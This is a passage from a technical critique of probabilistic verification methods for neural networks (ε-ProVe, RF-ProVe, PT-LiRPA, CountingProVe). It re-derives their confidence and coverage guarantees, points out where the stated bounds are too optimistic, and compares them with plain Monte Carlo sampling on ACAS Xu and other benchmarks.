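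The union bound should therefore include every box that the algorithm might test. In the experiments, ε-ProVe makes at most 18 cuts to reach any box, so the tree of cuts contains up to $2^{19}-1=524{,}287$ boxes. Each test uses new samples, so an impure box passes with probability below $0.995^{3500}$, or about $2.4\times10^{-8}$, regardless of earlier results. Multiplying this by the number of boxes gives a failure probability of up to 1.3%, not the stated 0.1%. Taking about 4,000 samples per box would lower it to 0.1%. False "unsafe" labels add almost nothing to the failure probability, because a box that could plausibly produce 3,500 safe samples will practically never produce 3,500 unsafe ones.

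Marzari and colleagues also mention a safer choice, which is to set $m$ to the number of boxes of the smallest size that fit into the region. With 18 halvings this is $2^{18}$, which would have led to 3,868 samples, close to the correct number. They also suggest guessing $m$ and doubling the guess until the algorithm returns no more than $m$ boxes, but this again ignores the boxes that were tested and not returned.

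Another remedy is to limit the number of tests in advance. With 3,500 samples per box, ε-ProVe can make up to 41,600 tests and keep the failure probability below 0.1%, as long as it then stops and leaves the remaining boxes unlabelled. The published runs were probably well within this limit. The run on ACAS Xu network 2_1 took 26.9 seconds, and the same network can process a million random inputs in 0.6 seconds, so ε-ProVe had time for about 13,000 tests. The error in the theorem therefore affects what a developer can claim, but it probably made little difference to these results.

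### How much of the safe set the boxes must cover

The second part of Theorem 4 concerns coverage. It assumes that the safe set can be divided into boxes whose sides are all at least $k\varepsilon$ long, where $k$ is at least 3. If so, the returned boxes cover at least a share

$$\left(\frac{k-2}{k}\right)^{d}$$

of the safe volume, where $d$ is the number of inputs.

This comes from placing a grid with steps of ε over the region. A safe box may begin and end partway through a grid cell, so each side can lose up to ε at either end. If a side is at least $k\varepsilon$ long, at least $(k-2)/k$ of it remains. With $k=3$, the guarantee covers only 1/9 of the safe volume for two inputs and 1/243 for five.

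The remaining grid cells are wholly safe, so ε-ProVe will return them unless it has already included them in a larger box labelled unsafe. The theorem rules out such an inclusion by requiring $R>1-\varepsilon^d$. At most a fraction $1-R$ of a box labelled unsafe can be safe, and under this condition that fraction is too small to contain a whole cell.

The experiments don't satisfy the condition. After 18 halvings, the smallest box has $2^{-18}$ of the region's volume, or 3.8 millionths, while $1-R$ is 0.005, about 1,300 times as much. Meeting the condition with the same $n$ for every box would take about 5.3 million samples per box, again allowing for all possible tests. That is 1,500 times as many as Marzari and colleagues used. If the running time grew in proportion, network 2_1 would take 11 hours instead of 27 seconds.

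Drawing more samples from large boxes than from small ones avoids most of that work. If a box is $v$ times as large as the smallest one, a safe cell fills $1/v$ of it, and about $20v$ samples are enough to find the cell with the required confidence. Each depth of the tree has at most $2^{18}/v$ such boxes, so it needs at most 5.3 million samples in total. Only the 11 largest sizes need more than the 4,000 samples per box already required for purity. This adds fewer than 60 million samples, or about half a minute at the speed of the million-sample runs.

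The assumption about the shape of the safe set is harder to satisfy. A ReLU network usually has slanted borders between safe and unsafe inputs, which no finite set of boxes can match exactly. The proof still holds if we apply it only to large boxes inside the safe set, but then it gives no guarantee for the strip along the border.

With many inputs, 18 cuts are also too few for a useful guarantee. (Marzari and colleagues give a range above 1 for the resulting ε, which can't be right for a region with sides of length 1.) Spread evenly over five inputs, the cuts leave boxes with sides of about 1/12. Even if the whole region were safe, $k$ could then be at most 12, and the theorem would guarantee only 40% coverage. With 22 inputs, some inputs are never cut at all, so $k$ can't reach 3 and the theorem guarantees nothing. How much of the safe set ε-ProVe finds in practice therefore has to be measured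 experimentally.

### Results

Marzari and colleagues tested ε-ProVe on a computer with an Apple M2 processor, using the settings above. Besides the small random networks and ACAS Xu, they used three networks that steer a mobile robot without a map. Each has 22 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 nodes and five outputs, one for each action. The property specifies an action the robot must not choose in a dangerous situation, such as when an obstacle is directly ahead. The reference rates come from the exact counter for the small networks and from a million random inputs for the others.

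| Network and property | Inputs | Safe boxes | Safe rate, ε-ProVe | Safe rate, reference | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model_2_20 | 2 | 335 | 78.50% | 79.1% | 0.4 s |
| Model_2_56 | 2 | 251 | 43.69% | 44.46% | 0.3 s |
| Model_2_68 | 2 | 252 | 31.07% | 31.72% | 0.3 s |
| Model_MN_1 (robot) | 22 | 545 | 64.72% | 67.59% | 60.6 s |
| Model_MN_2 (robot) | 22 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 0.4 s |
| Model_MN_3 (robot) | 22 | 845 | 52.95% | 55.93% | 75.5 s |
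| ACAS Xu on φ2, 32 networks with violations | 5 | 601 to 2,875 | 95.15% to 99.62% | 97.2% to 99.85% | 4.3 to 27.7 s |
| ACAS Xu 3_3 on φ2 | 5 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 0.4 s |
| ACAS Xu on φ3, 3 networks | 5 | 1 each | 100% | 100% | 0.7 s each |

(The exact safe rates for the three small networks are 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points lower here than in the earlier paper on counting, although the running times are identical.)

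ε-ProVe's safe rate is never above the reference. On average it is 1.27% lower in relative terms. This average includes five networks without any violations, for which the difference is zero, and without them it is 1.44%. For two ACAS Xu networks, 3_7 and 4_8, the printed difference is about a point smaller than the printed rates imply. Correcting both raises the overall average to 1.31%.

The shortfall is 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points with two inputs, 0.2 to 2.6 with five and about 3 with 22. This is roughly what we would expect if most of the shortfall comes from unlabelled boxes along the border. Eighteen cuts allow nine per input when there are two inputs, enough to divide each into hundreds of intervals, but only three or four per input when there are five.

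A small error in the safe rate can be a large relative error in the violation rate. For network 2_1, ε-ProVe finds 97.47% of the region safe, compared with a reference value of 99.25%. This leaves 2.53% that might be unsafe, more than three times the estimated violation rate of 0.75%.

The faster exact counter computed the violation rates of three of the ACAS Xu networks, so we can compare the upper bounds of both methods with the true rates. The bounds for ε-ProVe in the next table include the purity correction, $1-0.995\,V$.

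| ACAS Xu network on φ2 | Exact violation rate | Upper bound, ε-ProVe | Upper bound, CountingProVe | Time, ε-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4_3 | 1.43% | 3.11% | 3.61% | 18.9 s |
| 4_9 | 0.15% | 0.88% | 2.61% | 4.3 s |
| 5_8 | 2.2% | 5.33% | 4.65% | 27.5 s |

ε-ProVe gives the lower bound of the two for networks 4_3 and 4_9, and CountingProVe for 5_8. The guaranteed confidence is similar, at 98.7% for ε-ProVe after counting all possible tests and 99.2% for one end of a CountingProVe interval. But CountingProVe took about four hours per network on average for both ends, on a different computer. If a second round of 100,000 samples found no violations in the safe boxes, the bounds for ε-ProVe would fall to about 2.6%, 0.4% and 4.9%.

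For a network without violations, ε-ProVe stops after testing a single box, having run the network on 3,500 random inputs and found them all safe. These samples alone cannot prove that the network has no violations, but Marzari and colleagues confirmed this for Model_MN_2 and ACAS Xu 3_3 with the verifier VeriNet. For network 3_3, the purity guarantee gives an upper bound of 0.5% from the samples, compared with 2.54% from CountingProVe.

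Marzari acknowledges in the thesis that ε-ProVe may break the safe set into so many boxes that they are hard to interpret and can exhaust the computer's memory. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025) report such a case in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, which introduces a successor called RF-ProVe. On a control task called Dubinsrejoin, ε-ProVe was meant to cover 90% of the target set but ran into memory problems after producing 4,929 boxes that covered 85%.

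### Where to cut

The number of boxes depends heavily on where ε-ProVe cuts them. Marzari and colleagues compared five rules, called H1 to H5.

- H1 cuts the longest side at the median of the safe samples.
- H2 cuts the longest side at their mean.
- H3 picks an input at random and cuts at the median of the safe samples.
- H4 picks an input at random and cuts at their mean.
- H5 looks for the input and position that best separate the safe samples from the unsafe ones.

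Each entry in the table gives the number of safe boxes, the safe rate and the running time.

| Rule | Model_2_20 | Model_MN_3 | ACAS Xu 2_1 on φ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 731; 78.91%; 0.5 s | 1,196; 53.14%; 81 s | 3,540; 97.32%; 29.1 s |
| H2 | 678; 79.01%; 1.2 s | 739; 53.08%; 102 s | 1,613; 97.24%; 39 s |
| H3 | 2,319; 78.63%; 1.9 s | over 5 minutes | 22,853; 83%; 260 s |
| H4 | 1,757; 78.8%; 2.9 s | over 5 minutes | 31,515; 78.09%; 300 s |
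| H5 | 355; 78.5%; 0.4 s | 845; 52.95%; 75 s | 2,462; 97.47%; 26.9 s |

Choosing the input at random (H4) works badly on all but the smallest network. On ACAS Xu 2_1, H4 returned almost 13 times as many boxes as H5 and still missed about a fifth of the safe set. Marzari and colleagues chose H5 for the main experiments as the best compromise. It was the fastest on all three networks, although H2 returned fewer boxes on two of them. H1 and H2 also found slightly more of the safe set than H5 on Model_2_20 and Model_MN_3.

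The purity guarantee holds for any of these rules, provided that each new box gets new samples. New samples matter most for H5, which often places a cut so that all the existing samples on one side are safe. If ε-ProVe tested that side with the same samples, the side would pass automatically. The coverage guarantee needs a further assumption, that every cut halves the box or at least leaves neither part smaller than some fixed fraction of it. None of the five rules ensures this. For Model_2_68, H5 produced a box with an area of about $8\times10^{-8}$, nearly 50 times smaller than 18 halvings could produce.

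### An exact check of 252 boxes

To test the purity guarantee, Marzari and colleagues ran the exact counter ProVe on the 252 safe boxes for Model_2_68. It found no violations in 250 of them. The other two were unsafe on 0.031% and 0.0488% of their area. The paper and the thesis compare these figures with an allowance of 0.05%, but with $R=99.5\%$ the allowance is 0.5%, so both boxes had less than a tenth of the unsafe area allowed.

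The sampling rule should produce impurities this small. A box that is 0.0488% unsafe passes a test of 3,500 samples about 18% of the time, and one that is 0.031% unsafe passes about 34% of the time. At 0.5%, the chance is about one in 40 million. The guarantee permits much more impurity than is typical because it has to hold for all the boxes at once, with high confidence.

The two boxes are also tiny, and their violations together fill about five billionths of the input region. The safe inputs that the safe boxes miss fill 0.65% of it, so the uncorrected safe rate of 31.07% was well below the true rate in this run. However, a single run on a network with two inputs can't confirm a failure probability of 0.1%. That would take thousands of runs with different seeds, preferably on networks with thinly scattered violations, which are the most likely to produce impure boxes.

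## Later uses of tolerance limits: fewer boxes and sampled bounds inside a verifier

ε-ProVe builds a single tree of cuts, so its boxes never overlap, and it can need thousands of them to follow a slanted border. RF-ProVe, which Marzari and colleagues published in the proceedings of the AAAI conference in 2026, takes its boxes from many small trees and lets them overlap, which reduces their number. PT-LiRPA (2025), from the same group, uses samples inside a verifier to estimate the range of each neuron. Both methods start from Wilks's tolerance limits, and for both the stated confidence is higher than the proofs support.

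### How RF-ProVe finds its boxes

RF-ProVe lists the target set, which is the set of inputs on which a network gives a chosen kind of output, such as a particular steering action. To list safe inputs, the user chooses outputs that meet the safety condition.

A decision tree classifies an input through a series of comparisons, such as whether its third coordinate is below 0.4. All inputs that end at the same leaf form a box. A random forest trains many trees on random resamples of the same data and normally takes a majority vote. RF-ProVe uses the individual leaves instead of a vote.

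1. Draw 20,000 points uniformly from the region, and run the network to see which are in the target set.
2. Train a forest on these points, with at most five cuts between the top of each tree and any leaf.
3. Take one tree, and make every leaf that contains only target points a candidate box.
4. Accept a candidate immediately if it already contains $n$ training points. Otherwise, draw $n$ new points from it and accept it only if all of them are in the target set.
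5. Delete boxes that lie wholly inside others, and use 10,000 new points to estimate how much of the target set the boxes cover. If the coverage is below the user's goal, go on to the next tree.

For one box with purity $R=0.995$ and δ = 0.001, the formula from the previous section gives $n=1{,}379$. Marzari and colleagues calculate that 1,024 boxes need fewer than 1.5 million samples, which matches 1,379 per box and so doesn't account for the number of candidates. As with ε-ProVe, the remedy is to divide δ by the number of candidates, which raises $n$ to 2,761 for 1,024 candidates and to only 3,448 for 32,000. The number of candidates is easier to limit here than in ε-ProVe. A tree with five levels of cuts has at most 16 leaves with only target points, because a cut with only target points on both sides would serve no purpose. A forest of 100 trees therefore has at most 1,600 candidates.

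### Fewer boxes, but not always less time

Marzari and colleagues compared RF-ProVe with ε-ProVe, PREMAP and an exact method. PREMAP proves that its boxes contain only target inputs. The tasks were VCAS, which is another aircraft collision-avoidance system, and three controllers trained by reinforcement learning. The coverage goal was 90% for VCAS and the Dubinsrejoin controller, and 75% for the other two controllers. "Error" is the share of the returned boxes that lies outside the target set. The figures for RF-ProVe are averages over three runs.

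| Task | Method | Boxes | Coverage | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | Exact | 131 | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
| VCAS | PREMAP | 15 | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| VCAS | ε-ProVe | 122 | 90.48% | 0.02% | 0.65 s |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 15 | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
| Cartpole | PREMAP | 66 | 75.5% | 0% | 32.4 s |
| Cartpole | ε-ProVe | 72 | 76.47% | 0.27% | 2 s |
| Cartpole | RF-ProVe | 22 | 76.8% | 0.3% | 4.5 s |
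| Lunarlander | PREMAP | 97 | 75.1% | 0% | 85.4 s |
| Lunarlander | ε-ProVe | 440 | 76.51% | 0.5% | 12.2 s |
| Lunarlander | RF-ProVe | 42 | 75.63% | 0.3% | 59 s |
| Dubinsrejoin | PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| Dubinsrejoin | ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.02% | 0.3% | 260 s |
| Dubinsrejoin | RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.08% | 0.3% | 66 s |

The Dubinsrejoin controller has eight outputs in two groups of four, and the target set requires a particular output to be the largest in each group. RF-ProVe was the only method to reach the goal on this task, and it returned 1/36 as many boxes as ε-ProVe. On Cartpole and Lunarlander, it also returned far fewer boxes than ε-ProVe but took two to five times as long.

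The paper's coverage theorem doesn't apply to these runs, so the coverage figures are only measurements. The theorem requires more than $n$ training points in every grid cell with sides of 1/32. This adds up to over 1.4 million points for two inputs and 1.4 billion for four, while the experiments used 20,000. When the coverage is 90%, an estimate from 10,000 points has a standard error of at least 0.3 percentage points. RF-ProVe also stops at the first estimate that reaches the goal, which favours estimates that are too high. So 90.08% is weak evidence that the boxes cover 90%, and a new estimate after the run would be more reliable.

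Marzari and colleagues also ran RF-ProVe without the test in step 4, so that it returned every leaf with only target points in the training data. The error rose to 3.54% on Lunarlander and 3.43% on Dubinsrejoin, about eleven times the error with the test. On Cartpole it was 0.39%, slightly above the usual 0.3%. The test also reduced the number of boxes from 190 to 42 on Lunarlander and from 308 to 136 on Dubinsrejoin, with almost the same coverage. It added 20 to 40 seconds on these two tasks.

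### Reused training points

Step 4 accepts a large leaf without drawing any new points. The tolerance limit applies to a box fixed before sampling, but the tree placed its cuts around the points already drawn to make the leaf look pure.

Suppose a region has one input, and slightly more than 0.5% of it lies outside the target set, in tiny pieces spread evenly throughout. A test with 1,379 new points would wrongly accept a given long interval about 0.1% of the time. Among 20,000 training points, about 100 are outside the target set. There is about a 9% chance that some stretch contains at least 1,379 target points and none of these outside points. A tree can isolate this stretch with two cuts, and RF-ProVe would then accept it. With more inputs there are many more boxes to choose from, so the risk could be higher.

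A leaf typically has to fill about 7% of the region to contain 1,379 of the 20,000 points, so the shortcut affects the largest boxes, which contribute most to the coverage. The obvious fix is to test every candidate with new points, which takes only a few thousand more runs of the network per box. Another is to use training points that were not used to build the tree. A standard bootstrap resample leaves out about 37% of the data, and those points are independent of that tree's cuts.

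### Overlapping boxes

The second gap is in the last lines of the coverage theorem's proof, which derive the purity of all the boxes together from the purity of each box. This step assumes that the boxes' volumes add up to the volume of their union. That is correct for ε-ProVe, but RF-ProVe's boxes can overlap.

In a row of 1,100 equal cells, one box covers cells 1–1,000 and another covers cells 101–1,100. Five of the first 100 cells and five of the last 100 are outside the target set, and all the others are in it. Each box has five wrong cells out of 1,000, so it is 99.5% pure. The union has ten wrong cells out of 1,100, so it is only about 99.1% pure.

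What the purity of the individual boxes does guarantee is

$$\text{error of the union}\;\le\;(1-R)\,\frac{\text{sum of the boxes' volumes}}{\text{volume of their union}}.$$

The fraction on the right is the average number of boxes that contain a point of the union. If it is three, the guaranteed error rises from 0.5% to 1.5%. The measured errors of 0.06% to 0.3% suggest that overlaps added little error in these experiments. A second round of sampling, as for ε-ProVe, would bound the union's error directly.

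*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) also uses trees to choose boxes, but it then runs a verifier called CROWN on them. A proof is valid however the method found the box, so reusing the training data does no harm there.

### PT-LiRPA: sampled ranges for neurons

CROWN belongs to a family of methods called linear relaxation-based perturbation analysis (LiRPA). These methods are mostly used to prove robustness, meaning that no small change to an input alters the network's decision. Proving this means answering the verifier's yes/no question for a small box around the original input.

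LiRPA first finds a range from $l$ to $u$ for the weighted sum $z$ that enters each ReLU node. If the range includes both negative and positive values, the method replaces the ReLU with two straight lines, one below it and one above. The upper line satisfies

$$\max(0,z)\;\le\;\frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l).$$

The verifier replaces every ReLU with straight lines, which gives a lower bound on the network's output that is linear in the inputs. The minimum of this bound over a box is easy to calculate. If this minimum is positive, the network is robust. If not, the verifier splits the problem and repeats the process.

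The lines fit more closely when the ranges are narrow, but proved ranges tend to become too wide in deeper layers. PT-LiRPA replaces them with the smallest and largest values seen on random inputs, plus a correction. In a small example from Marzari and colleagues, one second-layer neuron has a proved range of −36 to 28, and the upper line is up to 15.75 above the ReLU. With 10,000 samples, the range is −35.96 to 21.9, and the largest gap falls to 13.6. The network's true output range is −33 to 18.9. For this output, CROWN gives a range of −42 to 24.3, and PT-LiRPA with the correction gives −34.9 to 24.3.

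Wilks's result alone gives a weak guarantee here, because it allows a small share of inputs to fall outside each neuron's range, and these shares add up. For 2,048 neurons with 350,000 samples each, we can be 99% confident only that the final bound holds on about 93% of the region. By comparison, running the network on 350,000 random inputs and finding them all safe would show, with the same confidence, that at most 0.0013% of the region is unsafe. PT-LiRPA is therefore useful only if its ranges hold for every input, which requires a limit on how far a sampled minimum can be from the true one.

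### How far a sampled minimum can miss

One limit uses the Lipschitz constant $L$, the fastest rate at which a neuron's value can change as the input moves. A sample within distance $\Delta/L$ of the true minimum's location has a value within $\Delta$ of the minimum. For $n$ samples and $d$ inputs, Marzari and colleagues derive

$$\Pr[\text{error}\le\Delta]\;\ge\;1-\exp\!\left(-n\left(\frac{\Delta}{L}\right)^{d}\frac{\pi^{d/2}}{\Gamma(d/2+1)}\right),$$

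where the last fraction is the volume of a ball with radius 1. The formula is correct for a region of volume 1 if the whole ball around the minimum fits inside it. With $\Delta/L=0.1$ and five inputs, 99% confidence then takes about 87,000 samples. A linear function has its minimum at a corner, where only 1/32 of the ball is inside the region, so the number rises to 2.8 million. With 20 inputs it is about $10^{22}$ even for a minimum in the interior.

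PT-LiRPA therefore uses a result from extreme value theory, which Laurens de Haan published in 1981. If the two smallest samples, $Y_1$ and $Y_2$, are close together, the true minimum is probably not far below them. de Carvalho (2011), in *Confidence intervals for the minimum of a function using extreme value statistics*, gives the lower limit as

$$Y_1-\frac{Y_2-Y_1}{(1-p)^{-1/a}-1}.$$

As the number of samples grows, the probability that the true minimum lies between this limit and $Y_1$ approaches $1-p$. The number $a$ describes how rare values near the minimum are. The share of inputs with values within $t$ of the minimum must shrink like $t^a$ as $t$ approaches zero. For a linear function of two variables with its minimum at a corner, these inputs form a small triangle whose area is proportional to $t^2$, so $a=2$.

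Marzari and colleagues estimate $a$ from the samples but print the exponent as $-a$ instead of $-1/a$. If the code does the same, the correction is too small whenever $a$ is above 1. Substituting the printed exponent into de Haan's limit gives a confidence of $(1-p)^{a^2}$, which for $p=0.01$ is 96% when $a=2$ and 78% when $a=5$. In the small example, the corrected range of one first-layer neuron ends at 6.99, although its true maximum is 7, but a single miss like this could occur with either exponent.

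The paper treats the ReLU's kink as an obstacle to using de Haan's result, and proposes splitting every ReLU whose range includes zero so that the network is linear on each part. The number of samples is a bigger problem, because the result describes a limit and no finite sample can show whether that limit is close. If a neuron's value drops sharply on one millionth of the region, 350,000 samples have a 70% chance of missing the drop, and the two smallest sampled values then contain no sign of it.

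This problem is worse for images. Suppose a neuron adds up 784 pixels with equal weights, and each pixel can change by up to $r$. The sum can fall by $784r$, but random changes mostly cancel, so the largest fall among 350,000 samples is typically about $75r$. This range is easy to calculate exactly, but ranges in deeper layers are not. On a network for handwritten digits with two layers of 1,024 neurons, the average correction was 8.78% of the smallest sampled value. A correction of that size would extend $75r$ only to about $82r$.

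### The confidence for the whole network

Each neuron's range has two ends, so for $m$ neurons the union bound gives a confidence of $1-2mp$. Marzari and colleagues calculated the 8.78% correction with $p=0.01$ and say this ensures at least 99% confidence in the final result. But with 2,048 neurons, $2mp$ is about 41, so the bound guarantees nothing. A confidence of 99% requires a $p$ about 4,000 times smaller.

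The correction grows roughly in proportion to $1/p$. In de Carvalho's experiment with a function whose minimum is 0, the smallest of 10,000 samples was 0.005 on average, and the lower limit was −0.04 at 90% confidence and −0.50 at 99%. Making $p$ 4,000 times smaller would turn the 8.78% correction into about 360 times the sampled value, which is far too large to be useful. For the main experiments, the paper states that $1-2mp$ is at least 0.99, which is hard to reconcile with the narrow ranges that make the method work.

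The formula also counts each neuron only once, but the verifier splits the region into parts and PT-LiRPA draws new samples for each one. With $B$ parts, the failure probability can be as high as $2mpB$.

### Results with sampled ranges

Marzari and colleagues compared the largest input change that each method could certify, averaged over ten images per network. CROWN with PT-LiRPA certified changes 1.6 to 3.62 times as large as CROWN alone. The largest gain was on a network that classifies small colour photographs, where the limit rose from 0.0024 to 0.0087. CROWN with PT-LiRPA also certified changes up to 3.31 times as large as those from PROVEN, another probabilistic verifier, and up to 2.26 times as large as those from randomised smoothing, which adds noise to the inputs. Smoothing certified a larger change on one of the seven networks (0.0063 against 0.0047), but it certifies the noisy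 classifier rather than the original network.

For an undecided problem, a larger certified change is an improvement only if the certificate is true. The paper compares PT-LiRPA with exact output ranges for one image. All ten of PT-LiRPA's output ranges contained the exact ones and were narrower than those of α-CROWN, a refined version of CROWN. The output ranges can contain the exact ones even when some neurons' ranges are too narrow, because the straight lines leave some slack and the last step covers the whole input region.

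The next table shows results on problems from the 2022 and 2023 verification competitions. Each pair gives α-β-CROWN alone, then with PT-LiRPA.

| Problems | Safe | Unsafe | Undecided | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu on φ3 | 42, 42 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | 26 s, 16 s |
| TLLVerifyBench | 15, 15 | 17, 17 | 0, 0 | 90 s, 92 s |
| CIFAR biasfield | 69, 71 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 | 1,554 s, 409 s |
| TinyImageNet | 15, 21 | 3, 3 | 6, 0 | 1,430 s, 426 s |

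The counts agree wherever α-β-CROWN decided every problem. PT-LiRPA adds eight "safe" verdicts, but the comparison provides no correct answers to check them against.

### What a false answer looks like

In RF-ProVe, random draws determine both the candidate boxes and the outcome of each test. The method can wrongly accept a box that contains more wrong inputs than its guarantee allows, but further sampling can reveal the error. If 0.6% of a box is wrong, 1,000 new points have a 99.8% chance of including at least one wrong input.

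PT-LiRPA estimates the neurons' ranges by random sampling, then uses them in later calculations as if they were correct. A false answer is a "safe" verdict for a region that contains a violation. The violation may fill only a billionth of the region, so more random inputs will probably miss it too, and finding it takes a targeted search or a complete verifier. An "unsafe" verdict that comes with a counterexample is easy to check by running the network once on that input.

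This difference matters if someone uses PT-LiRPA to speed up an exact counter or the last step of CountingProVe. Either end of CountingProVe's interval could then be wrong, because PT-LiRPA could misclassify a box as wholly safe or wholly unsafe. The failure probability would also have to cover every call to the verifier, across all boxes and all 350 repetitions.

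## Comparison with plain Monte Carlo

CountingProVe, ε-ProVe and RF-ProVe all run the network on random inputs, either to choose cuts or to label boxes. Plain Monte Carlo only draws inputs uniformly from the whole region, runs the network on each, and reports the share that are unsafe. Like CountingProVe, it gives an interval with a proven failure probability, and it does so for any network and any number of samples. In the paper on ε-ProVe, Marzari and colleagues nonetheless describe its result as only a probabilistic estimate, which makes it sound weaker than CountingProVe's "provable" interval. On the ACAS Xu networks for which both methods have published results, plain Monte Carlo's intervals are much narrower than CountingProVe's and take about half a second each.

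### The guarantee for plain sampling

Let $X_i$ be 1 if the $i$-th input is unsafe and 0 if it is safe, so that each $X_i$ has mean VR. The estimate $\widehat{\mathrm{VR}}$ is the average of $n$ independent draws. The proof uses Markov's inequality, as CountingProVe's does, but applies it to an exponential of the total. For any $s>0$,

$$\Pr\big[\widehat{\mathrm{VR}}-\mathrm{VR}\ge h\big]\;\le\;e^{-snh}\,\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[e^{s(X_1-\mathrm{VR})}\big]\Big)^{n}\;\le\;e^{-snh+ns^2/8}.$$

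The second step uses a lemma of Wassily Hoeffding's: for any variable between 0 and 1, the expectation in the brackets is at most $e^{s^2/8}$. The bound is lowest at $s=4h$, where it equals $e^{-2nh^2}$. The same bound holds for underestimates, so the chance of an error of $h$ or more in either direction is at most $2e^{-2nh^2}$. Setting this equal to δ gives

$$n=\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2h^2}.$$

An interval 3 percentage points wide ($h=0.015$) requires 11,774 runs of the network at 99% confidence. The formula doesn't contain the number of inputs, which affects only how long each run takes. In the ε-ProVe experiments, a million samples took 0.4 to 0.6 seconds both for ACAS Xu, with five inputs, and for the robot networks, with 22.

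Hoeffding's inequality works here, unlike for CountingProVe's estimates, because a single sample can return only 0 or 1.

The formula has to cover the worst case, a rate of one half, so it requires more samples than necessary when violations are uncommon. C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson published a better interval in 1934, based directly on the binomial distribution. If $k$ of the $n$ samples are unsafe, the upper end is the rate at which $k$ or fewer unsafe samples would have probability δ/2, and the lower end is the rate at which $k$ or more would. This interval is also valid for every $n$. At a rate of about 2.65%, about 900 samples are enough to make it 3 percentage points wide.

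### The same networks, counted and sampled

For property φ2 on ACAS Xu network 2_7, a million samples gave a violation rate of 2.65% in 0.5 seconds. Hoeffding's inequality puts the true rate within 0.16 percentage points of this at 99% confidence, and the binomial interval is about a quarter as wide. Marzari and colleagues reported that CountingProVe took 240 minutes to give an interval of 2.35% to 5.22%. The next table adds five networks, with 99% binomial intervals calculated from the published sampling results.

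| ACAS Xu network on φ2 | CountingProVe | Time | Sampled rate | Binomial interval | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2_1 | 0.45% to 5.01% | 246 min | 0.75% | 0.73% to 0.77% | 0.6 s |
| 2_7 | 2.35% to 5.22% | 240 min | 2.65% | 2.61% to 2.69% | 0.5 s |
| 3_3 | 0% to 2.54% | 245 min | 0% | 0% to 0.0005% | 0.5 s |
| 4_3 | 1.3% to 3.61% | 243 min | 1.44% | 1.41% to 1.47% | 0.5 s |
| 4_9 | 0.10% to 2.61% | 247 min | 0.15% | 0.14% to 0.16% | 0.5 s |
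| 5_8 | 1.96% to 4.65% | 241 min | 2.26% | 2.22% to 2.30% | 0.5 s |

The comparison is fair only if both papers used the same input region for φ2, and neither gives the region's bounds. The results suggest that they did. For all 33 networks that appear in both papers, the sampled rate falls inside the CountingProVe interval, mostly just above the lower end. These intervals are wide, so the exact rates from the follow-up by Marzari and colleagues are better evidence. For networks 4_3, 4_9 and 5_8, the exact rates (1.43%, 0.15% and 2.2%) agree with the sampled ones to within sampling error, if 2.2% is rounded to one decimal place.

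The same follow-up describes sampling methods as orders of magnitude faster than CountingProVe but slightly less precise. On φ2, however, plain sampling is both faster and more precise.

The extra precision matters for choosing between networks. All 34 CountingProVe intervals for φ2 contain every value from 2.35% to 2.50%, so they can't be used to rank any pair of networks. With a million samples for each of the 33 shared networks, Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound give 99% confidence that every rate is within 0.21 percentage points of its estimate, which is enough to rank almost three quarters of the 528 pairs. Sampling all 33 networks took about 17 seconds, while CountingProVe needed about 133 hours.

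Sampling also produces actual violations. Marzari and colleagues point out that CountingProVe counts at least 23,547 violations for network 2_7, but it doesn't list them. The million samples for this network include about 26,500 unsafe inputs, which a developer could inspect or use for retraining. (The figure of 23,547 is 2.35% of 1,001², the size of a grid with two inputs. ACAS Xu has five, so the true count on the grid is much higher.)

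### The samples behind a single cut

CountingProVe draws far more samples than plain Monte Carlo needs. The setting $m$ controls how many points it samples for each median, but the CountingProVe paper describes $m$ inconsistently. The pseudocode defines it as the number of violations sampled, while the appendix describes it as the number of samples and says that a larger number makes finding violations more likely. Marzari's thesis repeats both descriptions. The code could show which is correct, but the ProbVerNet repository by lmarza lists the CountingProVe code as "coming soon".

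The running times suggest that $m$ is the number of draws. For ACAS Xu, $m$ was 3 million. If $m$ were the number of violations to find, the first cut would take about 113 million draws on network 2_7 and 2 billion on network 4_9, where violations are much rarer. But the two networks took similar times, 240 and 247 minutes, and the runs on φ3, which has no violations, took about 215 minutes.

Before the first cut, the current box is the whole region, so these draws are an ordinary Monte Carlo sample. With the 1.5 million draws used for the small networks, the unsafe share of the sample is within 0.13 percentage points of the true rate at 99% confidence. If $m$ counted violations instead, there would be more draws and the estimate would be more accurate. CountingProVe uses the sample to place one cut and then discards it.

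CountingProVe repeats the first cut in each of the 350 descents it runs for each end of the interval. On Model_2_56, these first cuts use 1.05 billion samples from the whole region, enough to estimate the unsafe rate to within 0.005 percentage points. The published interval for this network is 3.37 percentage points wide. Counting the unsafe inputs among these samples could therefore give a far narrower interval without drawing more samples.

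CountingProVe ran on a desktop computer and the Monte Carlo samples on an Apple M2, but this difference in hardware doesn't explain why CountingProVe was slower. For network 2_7, 45 cuts in each of 700 descents add up to about 94.5 billion draws in four hours, or 6.6 million per second. At that speed, the desktop computer would need 0.15 seconds for a million samples, less than the M2 took.

### Precision and cost

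Monte Carlo becomes expensive at high precision, because halving the width of the interval takes four times as many samples. For a full width of $w=2h$, the number of network runs is

$$n=\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{w^2}.$$

By the formula given earlier, CountingProVe with perfectly balanced cuts needs about $2\ln(2/\delta)/w$ descents in total, allowing $\delta/2$ for each end of the interval. Plain Monte Carlo needs $1/w$ times as many runs of the network, so CountingProVe takes less computation only if one descent takes less than $1/w$ runs. For an interval 3 percentage points wide, $1/w$ is about 33.

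An actual descent on ACAS Xu takes about 21 seconds, enough time for the M2 to do about 40 million runs. The next table shows the estimated computation needed for a 99% interval on these networks. The estimates use Hoeffding's inequality for Monte Carlo and assume perfect cuts for CountingProVe.

| Width (points) | Monte Carlo samples | Time | CountingProVe descents | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
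| 3 | 11,800 | 0.006 s | 350 | 2 hours |
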